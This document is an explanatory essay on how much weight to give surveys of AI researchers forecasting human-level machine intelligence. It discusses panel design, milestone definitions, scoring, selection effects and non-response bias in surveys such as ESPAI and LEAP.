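# How much weight to give computer scientists' forecasts of machine intelligence

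## What panels of computer scientists are asked, and what they have answered

A forecast of machine intelligence is an estimate of when computers will be able to do the work that people now do, usually with a probability attached. Researchers have gathered such estimates by questionnaire since at least 2009, mostly from people who publish on artificial intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports two of the largest rounds, part of a series that began in 2016. The series is discussed well beyond the field. The paper on its first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to the *FAQ* on the method from AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads.

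People who answer such a questionnaire form a field-specific panel. The organisers choose them for their work in one field, here computing, and not for a record of accurate forecasting. Grace and colleagues write that researchers know the technology and how it has progressed, so they are well placed to make educated guesses. They also acknowledge that researchers are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical forces, such as investment and regulation, that affect the pace of progress.

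How much weight, then, does such a guess deserve? The weight of a forecast is how far it should move someone from what they would otherwise believe. A weighted average makes the idea concrete:

new belief = (1 − w) × own belief + w × panel's forecast

If a person gives some milestone a 20% chance by 2047 and then hears that a panel gives it 50%, her new estimate depends on w, the weight she gives the panel. She stays at 20% with w = 0, moves to 29% with w = 0.3, and adopts the panel's 50% with w = 1. Other ways of combining two opinions also need some kind of weight. The right weight depends on both the panel and the question, since the same people may deserve a lot of weight on next year's programming tools and little on the 2050s. Her starting figure also has to be her own. If she took the 20% from an article about an earlier survey, she would be counting the same researchers twice.

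### Four ways to assemble a panel

AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting large numbers of published authors to take part. In 2023 the team wrote individually to around 20,000 people, everyone it could find contact details for among recent authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal. It kept the invitation vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress", and paid those who took part, about 15% of the people it contacted. Publication was the only test of expertise, so nobody had to judge who else qualified. Each round reaches mostly different people, so a change in the headline date can reflect both changes of opinion and changes in who took part.

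A separate survey in 2019 shows that this hazard is real. The machine-learning researchers whom its organisers contacted for the first time gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares this with 2058 in the 2016 survey and treats the similarity as a sign of stable opinion. But the organisers also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and that group's combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

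A standing panel avoids this problem by returning to the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025 and questions its members about once a month. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so LEAP's "experts" are only partly computer scientists. The Institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who are people from any field selected for their unusually accurate record on past forecasting questions. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question they had also answered nine months before, on how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity, a "technology of the century", at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'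 from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. Because the same people answered both times, the modest rise reflects changes of mind, not a change in who was asked.

The organisers of a forecasting tournament score the participants, who therefore have a reason to think hard and report what they actually believe. Scoring works best on questions that resolve soon, because organisers cannot check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, domain experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, which allows a direct comparison between knowledge of a subject and skill at forecasting.

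The last design is the open call, in which anyone who comes across the survey may answer. The AI Digest survey is an example. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the 2025 results and invites readers to take the 2026 edition. An open call costs little to run, and a one-year horizon means that everybody soon learns who was right. But people who read long posts about AI forecasting are not representative of any profession. Epoch AI links the survey to an outlook in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities.

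### The milestones

ESPAI's best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions tell respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A technology that could replace every plumber therefore counts even if no one buys it. Respondents must also assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, so their dates for HLMI do not account for the chance that a war or a ban stops the work.

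Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies the same idea to jobs. Grace and colleagues call an occupation fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, again with feasibility as the test. FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. The 2023 respondents put FAOL some seventy years later than HLMI, though one might expect nearly the same date for both.

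ESPAI also covers 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to solving famous problems in mathematics. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, if it chose to.

LEAP's milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many meanings to which the Forecasting Research Institute gives a fairly exact one. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it may cost no more than five times what the equivalent human labour costs. (A footnote to the same post has a shorter gloss that speaks of "top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.)

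So LEAP's AGI is in most respects easier to achieve than HLMI. HLMI includes physical work, such as that of surgeons and electricians, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A system could meet LEAP's definition even if it could do no physical work and cost several times a worker's wage.

LEAP's panelists estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which this will happen if it does. This gives the question a way to be resolved even though AGI is hard to define. But the year they forecast may be later than the year AGI arrives, because some panelists may take longer to be convinced.

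### Medians and scores

Few of these surveys ask for a single year. ESPAI respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts draw a curve from each person's answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the first survey's median answers for FAOL were 50 years to a 10% chance, 100 years to a 50% chance and 200 years to a 90% chance. A news story that reports only "a century" leaves out the 150 years between the 10% and 90% answers.

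"Median" has two meanings here, and readers often confuse them. One person's median year is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A panel's median forecast is the middle answer when the organisers sort all the responses in order. LEAP's figures are medians of this second kind. For ESPAI's HLMI date, the analysts average the individual curves and take the year in which the average crosses 50%, so the date is neither kind of median.

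Any of these figures can hide deep disagreement, because a median can fall between two groups of experts and describe neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 one quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous questions in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

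Stated probabilities can be judged partly by their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Good forecasts need to be calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't make them useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

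The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a single event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% earns 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and organisers average over many questions. The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If a person believes that the probability is p but announces q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope of that expression in q is 2(q − p), so the minimum lies exactly at q = p, and any shading of the answer for effect costs her points on average.

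Brier scores are poorly suited to judging headline dates. A forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 will score 0.25 whether or not the machines arrive by then, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are equal. The 2023 respondents' less famous forecast, a 10% chance by 2027, will score 0.81 if HLMI arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't, but one event cannot establish calibration. The track record used to weight forecasts has to come from questions that resolve sooner, which is how superforecasters earn their name.

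### The headline dates

The oldest survey in the table is a questionnaire that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They too used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it less strictly: the machine only has to match an ordinary person's performance in most jobs. All the rows marked as history record opinions from before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

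| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Milestone | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (history) | 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | Their own, lower version of HLMI | 50% chance around 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI 2016 (history) | 2016 | 352 researchers | HLMI | 50% chance by 2061 |
| ESPAI 2022 (history) | June–August 2022 | 738 researchers | HLMI | 50% chance by 2060 |
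| ESPAI 2023 (history) | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,714 on HLMI | HLMI | 50% chance by 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 (history) | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | AI solves a long-standing open problem in mathematics | About 2054 |
| LEAP Wave 8 (current) | April–May 2026 | At least 264 experts and superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Experts: 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |

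The forecast dates published for a single survey can differ by one to three years, so the exact year is not reliable. The 2022 survey's figure first appeared as 2059 and later as 2060. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) attribute the change to small revisions in code and data cleaning.

The ESPAI date moved by only one year in the six years to 2022, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were little more than a year apart. The 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the added venues held much the same opinions as the rest, so the added venues do not explain the shift. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. Respondents may have learned something important from it, or a year of publicity may have swayed them, and it is impossible to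 tell which from the dates alone. Either way, someone who gave the 2060 date heavy weight in the summer of 2022 had to revise a great deal by the following autumn.

AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends with "sooner than we thought". The answer in the table concerns mathematics, a much narrower milestone than HLMI. It comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores various groups' predictions. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and sits on LEAP's panel. In the 2023 round, the combined answer to ESPAI's question on unsolved mathematics was 27 years, or 2050. Todd calls his 2054 figure a median, while the 2050 figure comes from averaged curves, so the four-year difference may reflect the method rather than any loss of confidence.

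LEAP's median expert forecast of 2050 assumes that the panel does come to agree before 2100, so it must be converted to an overall probability before it can be compared with the other forecasts. The experts give agreement an 80% chance, which makes the overall probability by 2050 roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their other conditional forecasts, a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, become 20% and 60%. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 by linear interpolation. These figures are rough, since the median probability and the median year may come from different people, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" still overstates what they answered. The superforecasters also gave agreement an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

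The same panel's answers to other questions seem to imply faster progress. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance to slow progress. A commenter who checked the full report argued that this summary misstates the responses, so an argument should not rely heavily on the 23% until someone has checked it against the question.

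These dates are in dispute because of what AI systems can do in late 2026. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. He says AI also seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that month, though the result still lacked formal validation when he wrote in late October, and validation could take several years. He also points to OpenAI's claim, reported in October, to have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems. In software, the evaluation group METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks the system can complete at a stated success rate. The record at 80% success doubled from an hour and a half to just over three hours while LEAP's panelists were still filling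 in the Wave 8 survey. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work. That is a different milestone from HLMI or LEAP's AGI, but it is hard to expect it so soon and still think HLMI or AGI is two decades away. On the other side, Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far, and HLMI includes physical work that mathematical proofs do not bring closer, such as wiring a house, which the 2023 respondents put 17 years away.

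## Find out how people came to be on the panel

A panel can be unrepresentative even if its organisers treat everyone they invite alike, because much of the selection happens before they send any invitations. Statisticians call it a selection effect when the people heard from differ from the people one wants to know about in a way that distorts the answer. On a panel drawn from one field, this can happen when people choose the field, when organisers decide who in it counts as an expert, and when only some of those experts take part.

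### Who enters the field

Imagine two equally able students choosing a subject for a doctorate. One expects machines to rival people within her career, and the other thinks that will take centuries. The first has an obvious reason to go into AI. Twenty years later she is an expert, and her forecast reflects both what she has learned and the hunch she started with.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a person's view of when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on mostly unrelated things, such as general optimism and a sense of how technologies have developed in the past. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, experts as a group will predict earlier dates than random people would if they became equally well informed. This bias should be stronger among people working on artificial general intelligence. Someone who thinks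 human-level AI is far off can still happily work on speech recognition, but she has little reason to join a project whose whole aim is to build human-level AI.

All this applies to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, as most forecasts of human-level AI do. If a forecaster instead extends a published trend line, anyone can check the procedure, whatever result she hoped for.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses the MIRI dataset to check whether the groups really differ. The dataset is a collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The analysts divided the predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. They then reduced each statement to roughly the first year in which the predictor seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not.

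The median person working on AGI gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside it. Among the most optimistic members of each group the gap was only about five years, and among the least optimistic it was at least sixty. So what the AGI group mainly lacked was people with very late dates, as one would expect if the sceptics had gone elsewhere. (The same pattern would appear, though, if working on AGI shortened everybody's estimate by the same proportion.)

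This rests on small samples. From 2000 onwards, the dataset has 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and everyone else. It also includes only statements people chose to make in public, and people who expect little to happen for a century seldom announce it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives 2037 as the median date, across the whole collection, at which human-level AI becomes more likely than not. When ESPAI's organisers surveyed researchers in 2016, the combined date for HLMI was 2061. The definitions differ, but some of the gap probably comes from who volunteers a prediction.

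How much of a twenty-year gap could be bias? AI Impacts treats the whole gap as a rough ceiling and reasons that most of any bias belongs to the smaller group. A little algebra shows why. Suppose that selection explains the entire gap G, that the leanings of the two groups cancel out over the field as a whole, and that a share s of researchers works on AGI. Then

bias of the AGI group = (1 − s) × G

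With G = 20 years and s = 10%, AGI researchers are 18 years too early and everyone else is 2 years too late. With s = 50%, each group is off by 10 years. This matters because the share of AGI researchers has changed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) could still describe those who pursued general AI directly as a small minority. Several of the largest AI companies now state it as their goal.

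Greater knowledge could produce the same gap. People who work on AGI may give earlier dates because they have studied the question more closely. If so, "correcting" their forecasts discards information. AI Impacts concedes that its data cannot rule this out. It also mentions wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take.

The cleanest way to tell selection from knowledge would be to ask first-year doctoral students in AI and in chemistry for their dates, and ask them again ten years later. A gap between the two groups in the first year would be due to selection, while one that developed later would be due to learning or to working among like-minded colleagues. ESPAI allows a crude version of this test. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on respondents'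 dates for HLMI. If growing knowledge led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, the veterans should have given earlier dates than the newcomers. This is weak evidence, because half the respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, which leaves few veterans to compare.

Short-term forecasts are another check, since people who know more should predict next year's progress better. Epoch AI reports that in the AI Digest survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted about as accurately as those who expected it later, so their early dates don't seem to come from better information.

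LEAP comes closest to providing AI Impacts' own benchmark, the outsider who has become well informed. Its superforecasters earned that label mostly by forecasting geopolitics, so nothing about their selection favours people drawn to AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, against 44 for the median expert. If people who choose careers in AI were too optimistic by decades, the experts should have expected much faster progress than the superforecasters. They expected only slightly more progress, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters had the slightly earlier date for AGI. Computer scientists didn't differ systematically from economists either. These comparisons are imperfect, since many of LEAP's economists chose to study AI and superforecasters read what experts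 write, but a bias of twenty years should still show up.

So there is little reason to add two decades to a 2026 panel's date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that surveys over-represent optimists, but it cites AI Impacts for this, so the warning shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. And a group can predict earlier dates than informed outsiders do and still be too late, as Todd's review of past predictions suggests.

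### Whom the organisers count as expert

A sampling frame is the list from which researchers choose people to invite to a survey. No later step can add the opinions of people who aren't on the list.

ESPAI selects its panel by publication. In 2023 Grace and colleagues drew it from people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. A doctoral student with one paper and a laboratory head with two hundred each count once. This rule misses engineers who build AI systems without publishing, including those whose employers keep their methods secret. It also misses nearly everyone who studies how economies absorb new technology.

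LEAP's organisers wanted prominent people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. That makes sense for a project about policy, though the people officials consult aren't necessarily the ones who turn out to be right. Murphy and colleagues started with the 200 most-cited authors in AI, then added 100 highly cited authors at earlier stages of their careers and the lead authors on the best-reviewed papers at NeurIPS and ICLR. The citation search included topics such as handwriting recognition, earthquake warning and mineral prospecting, so a person could rank among the most-cited authors in AI without having worked on anything resembling a general system.

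Of the 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Computer scientists therefore make up 22% of the panel, but the organisers weight the four groups equally, which gives them about a quarter of the total weight. The line between the groups is a little arbitrary, because a computer scientist who now works at an AI company counts as industry. The groups have agreed closely, so the mix has made little difference so far. But a headline about what LEAP's "experts" think mostly reflects the views of people outside academic computer science, so the breakdown by group is worth checking for narrowly technical questions.

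Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 shows how much a mix can matter when the groups disagree.

| Whom they asked | Character of the group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI (their definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Mostly theorists, often critical of large claims | 43 | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | Committed to AGI as a goal, mostly technical | 72 | 2040 |
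| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | Published researchers | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | Senior, mostly technical, many in the United States | 29 | 2050 |
| Everyone | | 170 | 2040 |

Three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or later, yet the combined median is 2040, largely because 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences. If you average the four medians instead, the same answers give 2047, seven years later.

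The ten-year gap between the medians of the AGI group and the most-cited authors is also only half the gap in the MIRI dataset, and it shrinks to one year if one compares means (2073 and 2072). The two groups differed much more on other questions. The AGI group gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. In the AGI group, 46% thought that whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into a computer) was one of the approaches likely to contribute most, compared with none of the most-cited authors.

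### Who comes forward

People answer surveys because the subject interests them, because they know the organisers, because they want their side to be heard, or for money. ESPAI's organisers tried to rely on money. In 2023 they offered $50 to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money was much more likely to answer, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. The payment, together with the vague invitation, gave researchers with no interest in the future of AI a reason to take part.

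Müller and Bostrom put their names on the survey invitation and said in it that the answers would be used in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Someone with no patience for the topic could therefore tell immediately what the survey was about. Two of the four groups they invited had attended conferences that the pair had organised or hosted.

A long questionnaire can also leave a panel younger, keener and less distinguished than the list of people invited. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) contacted 4,866 experts about a survey that took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 from AI policy. Economists who work on AI made up 22% of the economists on the contact list and 35% of those who took part. Well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates,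 made up 11% of the list, but only two of them took part.

Taking part in LEAP takes most of an hour every month, so participation depends heavily on interest. Murphy and colleagues checked who had accepted and found that about 14% of the people invited had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of respondents. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and it has put a lot of both into the risks of AI. Ties were defined broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of leading AI laboratories received 18% of invitations but made up 8% of respondents. Invited experts could also recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. The entry requirements for these recruits excluded only seven of those who enrolled, so friendship and shared outlook may have had some influence on who joined.

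The organisers then reweighted the answers to bring both shares close to those on the original list, and the results barely changed, which suggests that these two imbalances had little effect. But this kind of weighting makes the respondents resemble the list, so any bias in the list itself will remain in the weighted panel.

The AI Digest survey recruited its 421 respondents mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter, rather than from a list. Nearly three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, but only about 15% of the whole sample had more than five years of it. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The published researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023 gave a combined date of 2047 for HLMI under the same definition. Three quarters of the AI Digest respondents saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A group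 recruited this way can forecast well, and this one came close on most of the benchmark scores it predicted for 2025, but we can't infer from its answers what AI researchers in general believe.

Selection by concern is stronger still in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), which reports answers given in February 2026 by 59 people who attended an invitation-only meeting on existential risk. The survey defines AGI as a system that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including physical jobs. The median respondent put a 50% chance on it by 2033, and the latest answer was 2045. Two months later, LEAP's median expert gave a later date, 2050, even though LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work. Part of the difference comes from LEAP's reliance on agreement among its panelists, and most of the rest probably comes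 from who was invited to the meeting.

According to the survey's write-up, the respondents are a self-selected group who have already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One commenter added that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, so the meeting selects for people who expect AGI early as well as people who worry about it. Another complained that the organisers had invited people from one cluster of opinion, and an organiser replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk. It is fair, and the answers are a good guide to what that community thinks. But readers shouldn't treat the 2033 date as independent confirmation of the AI Digest figures. Epoch AI describes the outlook of the AI Digest respondents as fairly common within the AI safety community, so the two groups may have been influenced by much the same discussions.

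### What panelists know and what they stand to gain

A software engineer spends much of her time finding out what a client wants, working around an old database and fixing whatever broke overnight, and she can tell which parts of this work an AI tool already does. She usually knows less about how companies train the tool or how much better the next one will be. None of the surveys above sets out to recruit people like her. LEAP's list does include engineers at AI companies that have raised at least $500 million, such as Waymo and Databricks, but not the far larger number who write software for banks and hospitals.

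A researcher who publishes machine-learning papers knows which methods work, what her subfield has tried and dropped, and how fragile an impressive result can be. But her view may be narrow. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. An employee of a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that build the most advanced systems, may have used models that the public hasn't seen, but she has no special insight into how quickly hospitals or building firms will adopt them.

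All three have something at stake, and their interests don't all favor the same forecast. The engineer's salary depends on machines not doing her job, unless she sells the machines. Such interests may have influenced some answers in ESPAI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. These AI researchers most often named jobs in their own field, computer and mathematical work (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Pride would explain that, but so would the respectable argument that somebody has to work on automation as long as some jobs remain to be automated.

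Bold predictions can make an academic author's field seem more important, which helps her attract grants and students. They can also hurt her reputation, because colleagues remember the grand promises of human-level AI that researchers made in the field's early decades. ESPAI's promise of anonymity should weaken both pressures.

Employees of frontier laboratories often own shares whose value depends on what investors expect of AI. *The Economist*, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes, has suggested that the boldest talk about AI may partly be advertising. Leaders of these companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of LEAP's panel did. They may sincerely believe these predictions, because people who found or join a company to build AGI are the extreme case of the student who chose AI because she thought it was close. People who work on AI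 safety have an interest too, since their funding depends on others finding the danger real and fairly near. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for a good deal of AI safety work, funded ESPAI 2023 and the survey by Karger and colleagues, and was one of two funders of LEAP. Nothing suggests that it altered the results, but a funder's interests can influence which questions get asked.

But the people with the largest stakes are often the best informed, and a panel without them would be disinterested but out of date. The limited evidence suggests that where people work doesn't by itself change their answers much. LEAP's industry members forecast much as its other experts do. In ESPAI 2023, the median respondent from industry gave a 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome from HLMI, compared with 10% in academia, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups. Neither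 result is conclusive about the frontier laboratories. Only 20 of LEAP's 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and employees who agree to answer an outsider's questions every month may not be typical of their colleagues.

A forecast deserves more attention when it goes against the forecaster's interest, as when a laboratory employee gives a late date or a well-known sceptic gives an early one. When it fits her interest, it is sensible to ask what she has seen. Her interest no longer matters much if she can point to a result that others can check. If she can only say that she has seen things, the listener has to judge her honesty as well as her knowledge.

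### What to extract from a methods section

The following facts are usually in a survey's methods section or appendix, and a reader should write them down before looking at the headline date.

- The rule that put a name on the list, stated precisely enough to apply to a particular person, and the year it refers to.
- The relevant people whom that rule leaves out.
- The number of people in each profession who answered the question behind the headline, which may be far fewer than took the survey.
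- Each group's share of the result after weighting, and the population that the weights imitate.
- What the invitation gave away about the topic, the organisers and their views.
- The payment, and the time the survey took.
- The number of participants who came through referrals, newsletters or social media.
- Anything the organisers recorded about how near or how dangerous participants already thought advanced AI was.
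- Participants' employers and financial interests, the survey's funders, and whether the answers were anonymous.
- Separate results for each group, or, if the authors give only a pooled date, the fact that they do.

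## Estimate what the people who did not answer could change

In the 2023 ESPAI, 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses answered, a response rate of 15%. A reader who wants to know what AI researchers expect has to consider what the other 15,700 or so would have answered.

A response rate as low as 15% biases a survey's results only if the people who answer tend to hold different opinions from those who don't. This would happen if, for example, people who think human-level machines are centuries away were more likely to delete the email. If the organisers had chosen at random who could answer, the response rate could have been just as low and the answers would still have been a fair sample.

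A little algebra separates the two things. Let r be the response rate, R the average answer of those who responded and N the average answer that everyone else would have given. The average for everyone invited is r × R + (1 − r) × N, so the survey's error is

R − [r × R + (1 − r) × N] = (1 − r) × (R − N)

If the response rate is 15% and the researchers who did not answer would have given dates ten years later on average, the reported average is 8.5 years earlier than the average for everyone asked. At a 60% response rate, the same ten-year gap makes it four years too early. A lower response rate increases the error only if the two groups differ. If they don't, the reported average is right at any response rate.

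Raising the response rate can make a survey worse. If a group that campaigns about AI risk had urged its members to fill in the questionnaire, more people would have answered, but the panel would have been less representative. A large number of answers does not correct for who chose to respond. The 2023 round had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 round because it had more respondents, but this kind of interval accounts only for random sampling error and would be just as narrow if every sceptic had declined to answer.

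Grace and colleagues point out that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This answers the claim that researchers avoided this survey in particular, but it doesn't show that those who answered resemble those who didn't.

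### Two calculations

The first calculation is of the worst case. If 150 of 1,000 invited researchers answer, 75 of them give dates earlier than the reported median and 75 give later ones. The share of all 1,000 on the early side of that median is 7.5% (75 people) if the other 850 would all have given later dates, and 92.5% (925 people) if they would all have given earlier ones.

The same limits apply to ESPAI's date for HLMI, although it isn't quite a median. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The average among the 85% who did not answer might have been anything from 0% to 100%, so the average for everyone invited lies between 7.5% and 92.5%.

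The table gives the same limits for other surveys of researchers. It includes a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers and a 2022 survey of computational linguists, both with figures from Grace and colleagues. The last row is a 2024 survey that O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

| Survey | People invited | Answers | Response rate | If respondents split evenly, possible share of everyone invited on one side |
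|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% | 10.8% to 89.2% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 19.8% | 9.9% to 90.1% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15.0% | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | 6,323 (target population) | 327 | 5.2% | 2.6% to 97.4% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% | 2.1% to 97.9% |

The extremes are implausible because they would require every researcher who didn't answer to hold the same opinion. But as the last column shows, even the best response rate in the table leaves almost any result possible. Confidence in these surveys therefore has to come from evidence about the people who didn't answer, rather than from arguments about whether 15% is a good rate.

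The second calculation assumes a milder and more believable difference, in which people with dates later than the reported median respond at two-thirds the rate of people with earlier dates. Of every 100 respondents, 50 are early and 50 are late, but each late respondent represents one and a half times as many invited researchers as each early one. The early group is therefore 50 parts out of 125, or 40%, of the researchers invited. This makes the reported median the 40th percentile for everyone invited. The true median is later, at about the 58th percentile of the answers received. How many years later depends on how spread out the answers are.

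More generally, if late people answer at k times the rate of early people, the share of everyone invited who fall before the reported median is

k / (1 + k)

With an overall response rate of 15%, k = 2/3 means that 18.75% of the early people and 12.5% of the late people answered. Nobody running the survey would notice this difference. The same error would arise if 90% of the early people and 60% of the late people answered, even though the overall rate would then be 72%, which most survey researchers would consider very good.

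### What ESPAI's checks rule out

ESPAI's organisers have done more than most to find out about the people who did not respond. In its account of the method, AI Impacts mainly addresses the accusation that people worried about AI risk were especially likely to answer the survey and so inflated its estimates of catastrophe. Much of the evidence is less directly relevant to the survey's forecast dates.

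The $50 payment was for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes, and the organisers announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. This makes it unlikely that only enthusiasts answered. But $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer at a technology company, so the payment may have raised response rates more in some groups than in others. AI Impacts acknowledges that it could learn more by paying some people much more than $50 and comparing the results. If the extra respondents gave the same answers as the rest, that would be good evidence that the majority who did not answer are not unusual.

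The invitation didn't mention risk, so people couldn't easily accept or refuse because of their views on extinction. But they could still have been influenced by recognising the organisers. In 2022 Katja Grace tried different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and each had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, but a strong attraction to one organisation would probably have shown up.

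However, the invitation made it fairly easy to guess that the survey would ask for dates. It named AI progress as the topic and linked to earlier rounds, and the abstract of the 2016 paper is largely a list of predicted dates. A researcher who considers such predictions worthless could have declined for that reason. If such researchers also tend to expect HLMI later than others do, the reported date is too early, however well the invitation concealed the questions about risk.

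About 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, up from 73% in 2022. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered the most skipped one, which asked when the job of AI researcher would become automatable. For the estimates of extinction or similar disaster, AI Impacts works out a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out before the end and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. So people who left partway can't have changed the result much.

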